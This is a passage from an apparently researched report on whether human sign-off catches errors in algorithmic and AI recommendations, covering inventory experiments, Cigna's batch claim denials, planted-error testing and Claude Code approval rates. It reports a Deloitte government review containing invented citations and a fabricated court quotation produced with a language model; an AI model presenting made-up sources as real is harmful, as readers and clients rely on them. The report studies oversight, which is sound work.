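| Person, reviewing each of the language model's orders | 0.534 |

Reviewing each order worked better than either periodic guidance or the unsupervised AI, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Periodic guidance scored slightly below the AI alone, but that difference could be due to chance. With periodic guidance, a participant who noticed a problem just after a pause had to watch three more orders go out before she could mention it.

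This is an unusually good result for human review, because Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Measured against the better of each participant's likely solo result and the AI's, the average gain was clearly positive in the first game (0.048), but the estimates for the second (−0.012) and third (0.022) could both be due to chance.

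The average score could also rise without anyone doing better than they or the AI could alone, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game under two conditions, so Baek and colleagues compared whole groups. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less if each were given the better of their own solo score and the AI's, but only 30% score that low when working with the AI. Then at least 40% must have done better with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone. By this method, the minimum share who gained was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game, with wide margins of error.

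### How participants caught lost orders

The third game shows what the participants added. Some orders never arrived, but the game kept listing them as in transit. The formula orders the target stock minus what the shop has and what is listed as in transit. If the target is 100 units, the shop has 20 and a lost order of 50 is still listed, the formula orders 30 when the shop needs 80. The formula does not detect the lost order, so the shelves stay half empty.

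The language model sometimes recognised that an order was overdue and wrote it off. When it didn't, it followed the formula and ordered too little. In the later periods, participants consistently ordered more than it recommended. In the game with the blazer, they ordered less than the model in summer and more as autumn approached. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the language model reason about the same things but make somewhat different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

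The team's tests without people also help answer the question that the spare-parts experiments left open. On 1,320 cases, a language model either estimated demand and delivery times for the formula to use or saw the formula's order and could override it. Estimating the inputs worked better when orders arrived on time. When delivery times varied and some orders never came, estimating the inputs scored 0.218, against 0.385 for overriding the order. The formula had no way to handle lost deliveries, so better estimates could not fix its orders.

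This suggests a more useful rule than "inputs, not outputs". A reviewer should correct the input, such as an outdated farm boundary, when the rest of the calculation is sound. When the rest of the calculation is flawed, the reviewer needs the power to change the final decision. This would apply if software read the right boundary but treated every lost tree as illegal clearing.

The participants were volunteers in a class who played for no money or marks, and the person "alone" always had the formula's help. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models or a better way to give guidance could narrow or reverse the advantage of reviewing each order.

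### Why upward changes do worse

Many companies let planners adjust sales forecasts. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically improved them, especially when they were large.

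*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) found the same pattern in more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners were also more likely to move a forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it than when they lowered it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* attributes this difference to optimism. People raise forecasts because they hope a promotion or a new customer will work out, but they lower them for more realistic reasons, such as a customer cancelling. Large changes also take some courage, so planners tend to make them only when they have a very good reason. Small changes did little to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

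The merchants in the first spare-parts experiment made a similar optimistic bet each time they kept a slow-selling part, which may be one reason they lost money.

Pressure from others, as well as optimism, can bias an override. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, by Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers, describes another study of stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer. Only 7% of managers' overrides at company-owned stores were downward, compared with 37% at independently owned stores, whose owners worried more about cash. These downward changes made decisions worse, because the managers often left out a part that would probably have sold. A purchasing manager who reviews supplier flags may feel similar pressure from a factory that needs the supplier's components.

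The study also gives a rough idea of how well managers told good recommendations from bad. They overrode 48% of recommendations in the product category studied. In 38% of all decisions they intervened when they probably should not have, which leaves about 10% in which an override was right. In about another 10% they failed to intervene when they could have helped. The managers therefore corrected about half of the recommendations that needed it and overturned nearly half of those that did not, so *d* and *s* in the earlier cost calculation were almost equal. This estimate uses rounded figures and assumes that every mistaken override replaced a sound recommendation. The average also does not separate out the cases in which managers did better than the software, such as new parts and parts with volatile demand.

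Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software lacked. The planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little. In a conference summary, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger. If the software overestimated ice cream sales in a cold week, a planner may cut the next forecast even though the weather has changed. Planners may react more strongly when the software is called AI. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer, in which managers made larger adjustments when an AI system performed poorly.

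A company can correct a predictable bias without taking the decision away from its planners. If a planner's increases to the forecast have averaged 30 units when only 10 were justified, the software can keep a third of her next increase. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts improved them. The correction works only if the company has enough past outcomes to estimate the bias.

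### Changing the software, the screen or the right to override

Frequent overrides may be a sign that the software's instructions are impractical. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where workers receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to pack it. Workers deviated on 5.8% of packages. According to Christina Imdahl's slides on the study, about three-quarters of the box changes were to a larger box, and packing time rose by about 50%.

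Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. At other times, the prescribed arrangement is too awkward to carry out, or the worker does not want to try. For example, a set of mugs may fit in a small box according to the algorithm but take several attempts to pack.

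The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

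Packing time matters here because a lower override rate alone would prove little. Software can always reduce overrides by recommending what people would have done anyway. If reviewers at a meat buyer keep rejecting flags on farms with the same map problem, the buyer should check some of those farms to confirm that the reviewers are right, then correct the map.

At the fashion retailer Zara, the problem was more about what managers looked at. Country managers set clearance prices with software that recommends markdowns. A 2008 pilot raised revenue by almost 6%, yet managers often ignored the software when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven sales campaigns to find out why.

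The managers were supposed to maximise revenue, but they kept following an older rule of thumb based on how soon the stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week of stock raised the probability of deviating from the recommendation by 2.3%, and each additional price to set raised it by 6.8%. Franchise managers, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set. A heavy workload can therefore lead to more overrides as well as to rubber-stamping.

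Zara first added the expected revenue to the screen, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the software's recommendations. It then added a reference point that made the revenue figure easier to interpret. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. A supplier score of 87 is similarly hard to interpret, and a reviewer would learn more from a note that 15 of the last 100 suppliers with that score had broken the rules.

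The online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether software can predict which overrides to block. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sets most prices automatically but lets category managers override them with larger discounts. For each proposed change, the company can compare the profit margins it predicts at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Three of the paper's authors worked at Zalando.

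The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that this comparison rated as poor. Blocking them raised profit. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, because it removed good decisions along with bad ones. Overrides that the comparison rated as good increased profit.

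A likely weakness was that managers gave a product the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. Pricing managers then had to approve these proposals, but they looked only at the overall discount level and approved products in batches that could number thousands, so they could not catch a bad price for an individual product.

### From stock and prices to suppliers

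Companies make stocking and pricing decisions often, can reverse most of them and soon see how they turned out. Zalando usually revises its prices once a week. If a shop runs out of brake discs, the retailer can order more and knows roughly what the mistake cost. A company can therefore find out which kinds of override make money, on which products and by which merchants. Routine supply chain reorders share these features, so the experimental results apply to them fairly directly.

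Supplier exclusions meet almost none of these conditions. The analysis of the forecast experiment used 454,252 observations, while the buyer in the earlier example had 585 flags. A retailer that removes a part from one store can still see how it sells in the others, but a buyer that suspends a farmer has no such comparison and may never learn whether the suspension was right.

The retailer could also safely ignore its merchants at random, since the worst result was a few lost sales or some unsold stock. A buyer that ignored its reviewer at random would suspend farmers she had found innocent, or keep buying from a factory where she had found forced labour. Profit would also be a poor measure of those decisions, because a supplier that underpays its workers may well be the cheapest.

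Participants in the inventory game could find a lost order because their shelves stayed empty, but a missed violation produces no such sign because the goods still arrive on time.

The experience with new car parts applies better to decisions about suppliers, because a new supplier also has little recorded history, and a purchasing manager may know things about it that no database contains. In the spare-parts trade, such knowledge came from friendly conversations with suppliers. But a reviewer deciding whether to exclude a supplier needs evidence that someone else can check, because the friendly contact may be the person under suspicion.

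Companies can check reviewers' changes to ESG figures, as they can with sales forecasts. If a reviewer changes an emissions figure from 200,000 tonnes to 200, a colleague can compare both numbers with the supplier's records within days. A company could collect a few hundred such corrections in one reporting season and learn which reviewers improve the figures, on what kinds of data, and whether their changes tend to understate emissions.

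## Surveys and documented cases of sign-off in practice

Few companies that require a sign-off have tested it in a field experiment, so the evidence on everyday practice comes from surveys, leaked documents, court files and press reports. The surveys are the least useful of these because they are mostly about policies, confidence and preferences. It is hard to find independent surveys from 2025 or 2026 that cover who approves AI recommendations and how often the approvers override them.

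### Surveys of procurement staff

Procurement Tactics & Suplari's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Procurement 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 121 procurement professionals on six continents. Procurement Tactics sells training and Suplari sells procurement software with AI agents, so both gain if buyers feel unprepared. Of the respondents, 47% used AI every working day, but only 17% worked for an organisation that enforced an AI policy. Another 11% had a policy that people did not follow consistently, 31% were still working on one, and 41% had no plans for one. The headline that 83% have "no AI policy" is too strong because it includes the 11% whose organisations had one.

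As those 11% illustrate, a reported policy is weak evidence of actual review. A company can truthfully say that a manager approves every supplier exclusion whether the manager phones each supplier or approves 50 exclusions in a minute, and the person answering may not know which happens. In the same survey, top executives rated their organisation's AI readiness at 2.4 out of 5, while analysts and specialists rated theirs at 1.9. Only about six executives took part, so the gap could be due to chance, but senior staff often know the rules better than they know how people work around them.

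The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 chief procurement officers in January and February 2026 and found that 36% were very confident they could redesign roles and processes around AI. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that 65% of executives prefer to have a human in the loop, while 56% of leaders are unsure whether their company has an AI governance policy. Leaders who don't know whether a policy exists are unlikely to know who must approve AI decisions. None of these figures measures how often people override those decisions.

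### How Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials

The most detailed account of sign-off in practice concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. The cases are medical claims rather than supplier files, but the arrangement is similar. Software selects cases to reject, a qualified person must approve the rejection, and the loss falls on someone outside the company. Unusually, internal records also showed how long the approvals took.

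In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's system for reviewing claims. Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

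Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 of them. At five minutes each, these would have taken her about five years of full-time work. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

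The savings depended on denying claims without reading the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test than to review it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Even a $200 review would have cost more than the denial saved.

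A buyer that counts only its own cost of replacing a small supplier faces the same arithmetic.

One of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it, calling it medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who had read his medical record found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

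Neither his case nor the other published figures show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Many of the claims may have been for tests that the plans did not cover. Appeals are little help in estimating the number of wrong denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that nobody loses care because the review happens after treatment. When reporters asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description incorrect but declined to give details.

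### What the Cigna lawsuit has settled so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. State law allows only a doctor or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied because its doctors made the final decision.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, so he decided only that the case could continue, not that the allegation was proven.

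A judge allowed only part of the patients' case against Cigna to proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the plan members' interest, went ahead. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, the claims for unpaid benefits failed because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

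Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, also had no evidence that PxDx had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that Cigna sends a separate letter to the patient and the healthcare provider for every PxDx denial, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but could not show it.

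A suspended supplier could easily make the same mistake, because it cannot see whether software or a purchasing manager made the decision. Only the buyer's records can show this, so the suspension notice should describe the software's role and who reviewed its recommendation.

In its formal reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. PxDx seems closer to a lookup table than to modern AI, but this makes little difference to the value of the sign-off, since a doctor who never opens the file cannot correct the errors of either.

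Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Under the schedule both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The trial date is 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. If the case reaches trial, the public may learn much more about what the doctors did before signing.

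### Invented references in a Deloitte report

The Australian case also lies outside supply chains, but it involves a document similar to an ESG report, a long text in which every claim should have a source. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps enforce the rules for people on unemployment benefits. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

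Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. He told the Associated Press that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that made no sense for her. The footnote would have looked normal to a reader who didn't know the field as he did.

Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, published in October 2025, it disclosed that its team had used a language model from OpenAI. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the invented sources give readers good reason to doubt the conclusions that rest on them.

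It is unclear who at Deloitte checked the references or how long they took, so we cannot tell from this case whether a reviewer was careless or was never given the task. The check would not have taken long. At three minutes per reference, one person can look up 140 references in seven hours.

### Delivery drivers and Amazon's software

Amazon Flex is a case closer to supplier disqualification, because its self-employed drivers sell Amazon a service and Amazon can drop them by closing their accounts. The drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. In 2021 Bloomberg interviewed former Amazon managers and 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dropped them.

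Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old driver in Phoenix, had delivered parcels for Amazon for almost four years when an automated email ended his contract. He said the software had marked him down for problems he couldn't control, such as locked apartment buildings. He appealed and lost. Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon had expected such mistakes but considered it cheaper to trust the software than to pay people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace.

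Amazon said the drivers' accounts were anecdotal and did not represent the experience of most Flex drivers, and that it investigated appeals. Fifteen interviews cannot show how often the software was wrong. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of the review without figures on how many drivers Amazon drops or how long its staff spend on an appeal. The Amsterdam court faced a similar problem with Uber, but it could treat the company's failure to show real human involvement as a reason to rule against it.

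In Normandin's case, any human review came after the decision, which makes it an appeal rather than a checkpoint. The reviewer would have needed evidence, such as a photograph or a message from the customer, that a particular building was locked on a particular afternoon.

### How planners confirm a plan at Microsoft

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes human sign-off at Microsoft, which uses optimisation software to decide which supplier's servers go to which data centre, and when. Planners confirm that the plan meets the company's needs and make sure that others carry it out. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft.

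Planners often cannot see the reason for a decision because the calculations are so complex. They used to ask the engineers who built the software, and several rounds of questions could delay the plan by days. Now they can ask a language model, for example, how much it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. The model translates the question into a small change to the mathematical problem, the optimisation software solves the revised problem, and the planner sees the difference in cost.

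This makes it much easier to question a recommendation. A planner who has to wait three days for an answer will probably let a small doubt go. But Simchi-Levi and colleagues put the language model's accuracy at around 90%, so the planner may get a wrong answer about one time in ten. If the software uses an outdated shipping price, the original plan and the answer to the planner's question will contain the same mistake. The account doesn't include how often planners reject a plan, before or after the change.

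### Approval rates for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have better data on approvals than most employers because their software records every click. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. It argued that people stop paying attention after many prompts, and introduced software that makes some of the decisions for them. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if it interrupts people less, but the figure also makes the company's own safeguard look weak.

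A rate of 93% is compatible with both careful and careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of which are harmful.

| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, out of 50 | 45 | 3 or 4 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 950 | 25 | 66 or 67 |
| All requests rejected | 70 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The inattentive user in this example rejects 7% of requests at random. Telling this user apart from an attentive one requires knowing which requests were harmful. If harmful requests are very rare, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly everything.

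Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Monitoring suits programmers because they can usually undo a change.

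### Errors that a reviewer stopped

Published cases in which a reviewer stopped a wrong recommendation are much harder to find. The outside doctor in van Terheyden's case did correct an error, but only after Cigna had refused to pay. According to TechTarget, Mercury, a company that ships medical samples, found that its internal chatbot was using outdated files that contradicted newer ones. Mercury cut off the chatbot's access to the company's wider data and rebuilt it on verified documents. In this case people noticed bad output, but they corrected the system rather than an individual decision.

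In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had a second source of information, an understanding of how the system could fail, and enough authority for his judgement to count, all of which a good reviewer needs.

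His decision only became widely known in the 1990s. Companies have their own reason to keep such cases quiet, because publishing one means admitting that the software was wrong. When a mistake is prevented, there is also no victim to complain and no lawsuit to bring documents to light. Often nobody can confirm that the reviewer was right, for instance when she rejects a forced-labour flag.

Published failures therefore cannot show how often human review fails. The experiments with car parts and the inventory game are better evidence that people do catch errors, because the researchers counted both good and bad interventions.

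### Who takes the blame

In these cases, the people who could most easily have prevented the error were often not the ones who paid for it.

| Case | Who took the blame | Who bore the cost | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | The company in court; three doctors by name in the press | Patients who paid bills that Cigna should have covered | Executives who designed the batch sign-off; doctors, by refusing to sign |
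| Deloitte | The firm | Deloitte, through the refund; readers who relied on the references | Whoever released the report without looking them up |
| Amazon Flex | The driver, until the press took up his case | The driver | Managers who set the rules and decided how much to spend on appeals |

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, she writes, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

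One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They reduced the emergency cooling and received much of the early criticism, although the designers had given them a misleading panel. A reviewer who sees "high risk, verified" is in a similar position if "verified" means only that the software finished running.

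Cigna's doctors partly fit this account. They did not design PxDx, and Dopke could not have read 121,000 files. But they were qualified doctors who chose to sign medical decisions without looking at the patient's record, and the operators at Three Mile Island never had such a choice. The patients also sued the company rather than the doctors, and in the Deloitte case the firm likewise took the blame.

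This does not refute Elish, because reporters and lawyers look for a company to hold responsible and seldom learn whom it blames internally. If a purchasing manager loses her job over a supplier she had two minutes to check, newspapers probably won't report it.

Defenders of sign-offs can reply that without a named approver, an affected person has nobody to challenge. The Cigna case gives this reply some support, mainly through the patients' lawsuit. State law reserved these decisions for health professionals, and Cigna's own policies promised a medical director's judgement, so the patients could argue that no doctor had really decided. If the law and the policies had allowed software to deny claims, the average of 1.2 seconds that doctors spent on each one would have mattered much less. The name on the letter did little for van Terheyden, who won because he could take his case to an outside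 doctor who read the record.

A corporate supplier usually has no such law, but it could ask for a similar promise in its contract, for instance that a manager with authority to reject the software's advice will read its evidence before any suspension. If the buyer then suspends the supplier within seconds of the flag, the supplier could argue that the buyer broke the contract.

The reply does not address Elish's concern about fairness to the reviewer, but a company can meet both concerns by dividing the responsibility, as PwC Singapore does. The manager who gave the reviewer two minutes per case should be accountable for that limit, and the notice to the supplier should identify someone who can change the decision.

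## How to measure whether a checkpoint works

A manager who is accountable for her reviewers' time limit needs to know how many errors they catch within it. She probably already has their approval rate, but that doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Suppose Anna and Ben each review 1,000 recommendations and approve 980 of them, so both have an approval rate of 98%. Anna's software makes 20 errors, and she rejects all 20. Ben's software makes 100 errors, and he rejects 20 of them, so 80 wrong recommendations take effect.

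*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, suggests comparing the override rate with the software's measured error rate. This would expose Ben, who rejected 2% of recommendations when 10% were wrong, but not Clara, who rejects 20 recommendations at random when 20 are wrong. Her override rate matches the error rate, even though on average she catches less than one error. To tell Anna from Clara, the company has to know which recommendations were wrong.

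### Planted errors

A company can find out by planting errors of its own. At the meat buyer, this could work as follows:

1. A colleague takes an old case in which a field visit showed that the farm had followed the rules.
2. She adds a plausible false flag, for instance by moving the farm's boundary so that it includes a neighbour's clearing.
3. She puts the case in the ordinary queue without marking it as a test.
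4. The system records the reviewer's decision and withdraws the case before it can lead to a suspension.
5. The reviewer learns that it was a test and what she missed.

The share of planted errors that she rejects is an estimate of *d*, the share of wrong recommendations she corrects. With few tests it is a rough one. Suppose she catches 40 of 50. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result. With *p* as the observed rate and *n* as the number of tests, it is

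**(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so a company that wants its reviewers to catch 75% could not tell whether she does. If she caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to 74–85%.

A reviewer who catches all 50 could still have a miss rate of about 6% for such errors, because a reviewer with that rate would catch all 50 about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ is 4.5%).

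A reviewer who rejects everything would also get a perfect score. The buyer therefore has to plant correct flags too, using suppliers with confirmed violations, to estimate how often the reviewer overturns a sound recommendation (*s*).

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A buyer that always plants wrong boundaries won't learn whether reviewers catch forged permits. Planted errors are also difficult to use in supplier files, because a good reviewer phones the farmer. Her call would either alarm a real farmer or reveal the test, so a colleague may have to play the farmer.

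### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted test items for more than twenty years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scans of 1–4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat and learns at once whether it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass an exam before they return to the job.

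*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. The paper measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. A common minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after an average of 125 planted images per screener, and 0.8 after 214.

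The Spearman–Brown formula converts these figures to other numbers of tests. If the number of tests changes by a factor of *k*, a reliability of *r* becomes

**k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)**

Cutting the number of tests from 125 to 50 makes *k* 0.4, so reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.48. At this airport, roughly half of the variation in scores from 50 tests would have been due to luck. Supplier reviewers may differ from each other more than trained screeners do, which would make 50 tests more informative, but a buyer still should not punish a reviewer for missing ten of them.

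Tests that are too easy also give less reliable scores. As the average score at the airport rose above 90%, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189, because most screeners were close to the maximum. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had found something similar. With an easy set of images for cabin bags, reliability never exceeded 0.58, even over several months. With a harder set for checked bags, it reached 0.70 within one month, though the two systems also differed in other ways. Individual cabin screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of the bags without a planted image, so some may have scored well because they raised alarms more readily.

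A test also has to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. The figure was 65% for threats lying among loose items in a tray, such as a gun on top of a small purse, but 8% for threats inside bags. Similarly, a buyer would probably do best to plant errors in full, untidy files.

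Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on planted images predict real performance by comparing them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored better on planted images found more, but scores were higher on planted images than in the covert tests. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers than for predicting how many real errors they will miss.

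Results can be far worse when the testers are trying to beat the system. ABC News reported in 2015 that US screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, and Fortune (2017) cited a failure rate of around 80% in later ones. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they don't measure image reading alone. But they are closer to the case of a factory manager who hides forced labour than tests with stored pictures are, because the manager is also trying to avoid being caught.

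Somebody also has to collect the results. The US government's audit office, GAO (2016), found that in every year it examined, airports had failed to send planted-image results to the national database because software was incompatible and uploads were not automatic.

### Measures that use real cases

Planted errors cannot reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, so a company should also re-examine real decisions.

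One way to estimate how many errors a checkpoint misses is to give some files to a second reviewer who sees neither the AI's answer nor the first reviewer's. A third person settles any disagreement. Suppose the first reviewer found 40 errors, the second found 30, and 24 of these were errors they both found. The second reviewer found 60% of the errors that the first had found. If she also found 60% of all errors, there were 50 in total, and the two reviewers together missed four.

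Four is probably too low, because both reviewers tend to get hard cases wrong. Reviewers with the same training may also agree on a wrong answer. The method is also expensive, since each file needs a second full review.

Later checks are more accurate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, how severe it was, and whether it was found during review, after review or once the work was in use. A buyer could do the same for suspensions, but it has to follow up rejected flags as well as approved ones.

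In the earlier example with 585 flags, the careful reviewer approved 180 suspensions and rejected 405 flags. Suppose inspectors later visit random samples of 40 suspended suppliers and 45 suppliers she cleared. They find that 22 of the 40 suspensions were wrong and that one of the 45 cleared suppliers was a violator.

| | Approved suspensions | Rejected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 180 | 405 |
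| Inspected | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions found | 22 | 1 |
| Estimated wrong decisions in total | 99 | 9 |
| Estimated right decisions in total | 81 | 396 |

She therefore corrected 80% of about 495 false flags (99 + 396) and overturned 10% of about 90 correct ones (81 + 9). If the inspectors had visited only suspended suppliers, the buyer would not have learned about the violators she let off. But the sample contained only one violator, so the true number she let off could be anywhere from about two to 47.

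More worryingly, 55% of the suspensions were wrong, even though she corrected four out of five false flags. The false flags had so far outnumbered the correct ones that many remained after a careful review.

Later checks also have biases. A wrongly suspended farmer may have sold his land by the time an inspector arrives, and a clean inspection doesn't prove that a factory treats its workers well. Inspections may also cost more than the original review.

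Time per case is easy to measure, and a very short time can prove that nobody read the file, as with Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds. A long time doesn't prove that anybody thought about the case, since reviewers who know that the company is timing them can leave a file open while they do something else. A change in speed also doesn't reliably show a change in quality. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new screen that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

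Appeals are informative because suppliers may bring new evidence, but those who appeal are not a random sample. If 30 of the 180 suspended suppliers appeal and 15 win, the buyer has reversed half of the appealed suspensions and 8% of all suspensions. Neither figure matches the true error rate of 55%. A small farmer may not appeal because he doesn't know how, and a violator whom the reviewer let off has no reason to. The buyer should study successful appeals to learn what went wrong, but should estimate the error rate from random checks.

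### How automation can weaken the reviewer

A reviewer who passes these tests today may not pass them in five years, because skills fade without practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains this problem with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets little practice, but by the time she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already and the work requires more skill than normal.

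Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors would never have done so. The same could happen at the meat buyer, where the first reviewer may have visited ranches for years before the software arrived and her replacement may know them only by their scores.

A company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". It is more feasible at the buyer's checkpoint because the reviewer can obtain evidence that the software lacks. Requiring her to keep a log will not ensure that she obtains it. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and a reviewer can just as easily type "evidence checked" without obtaining any.

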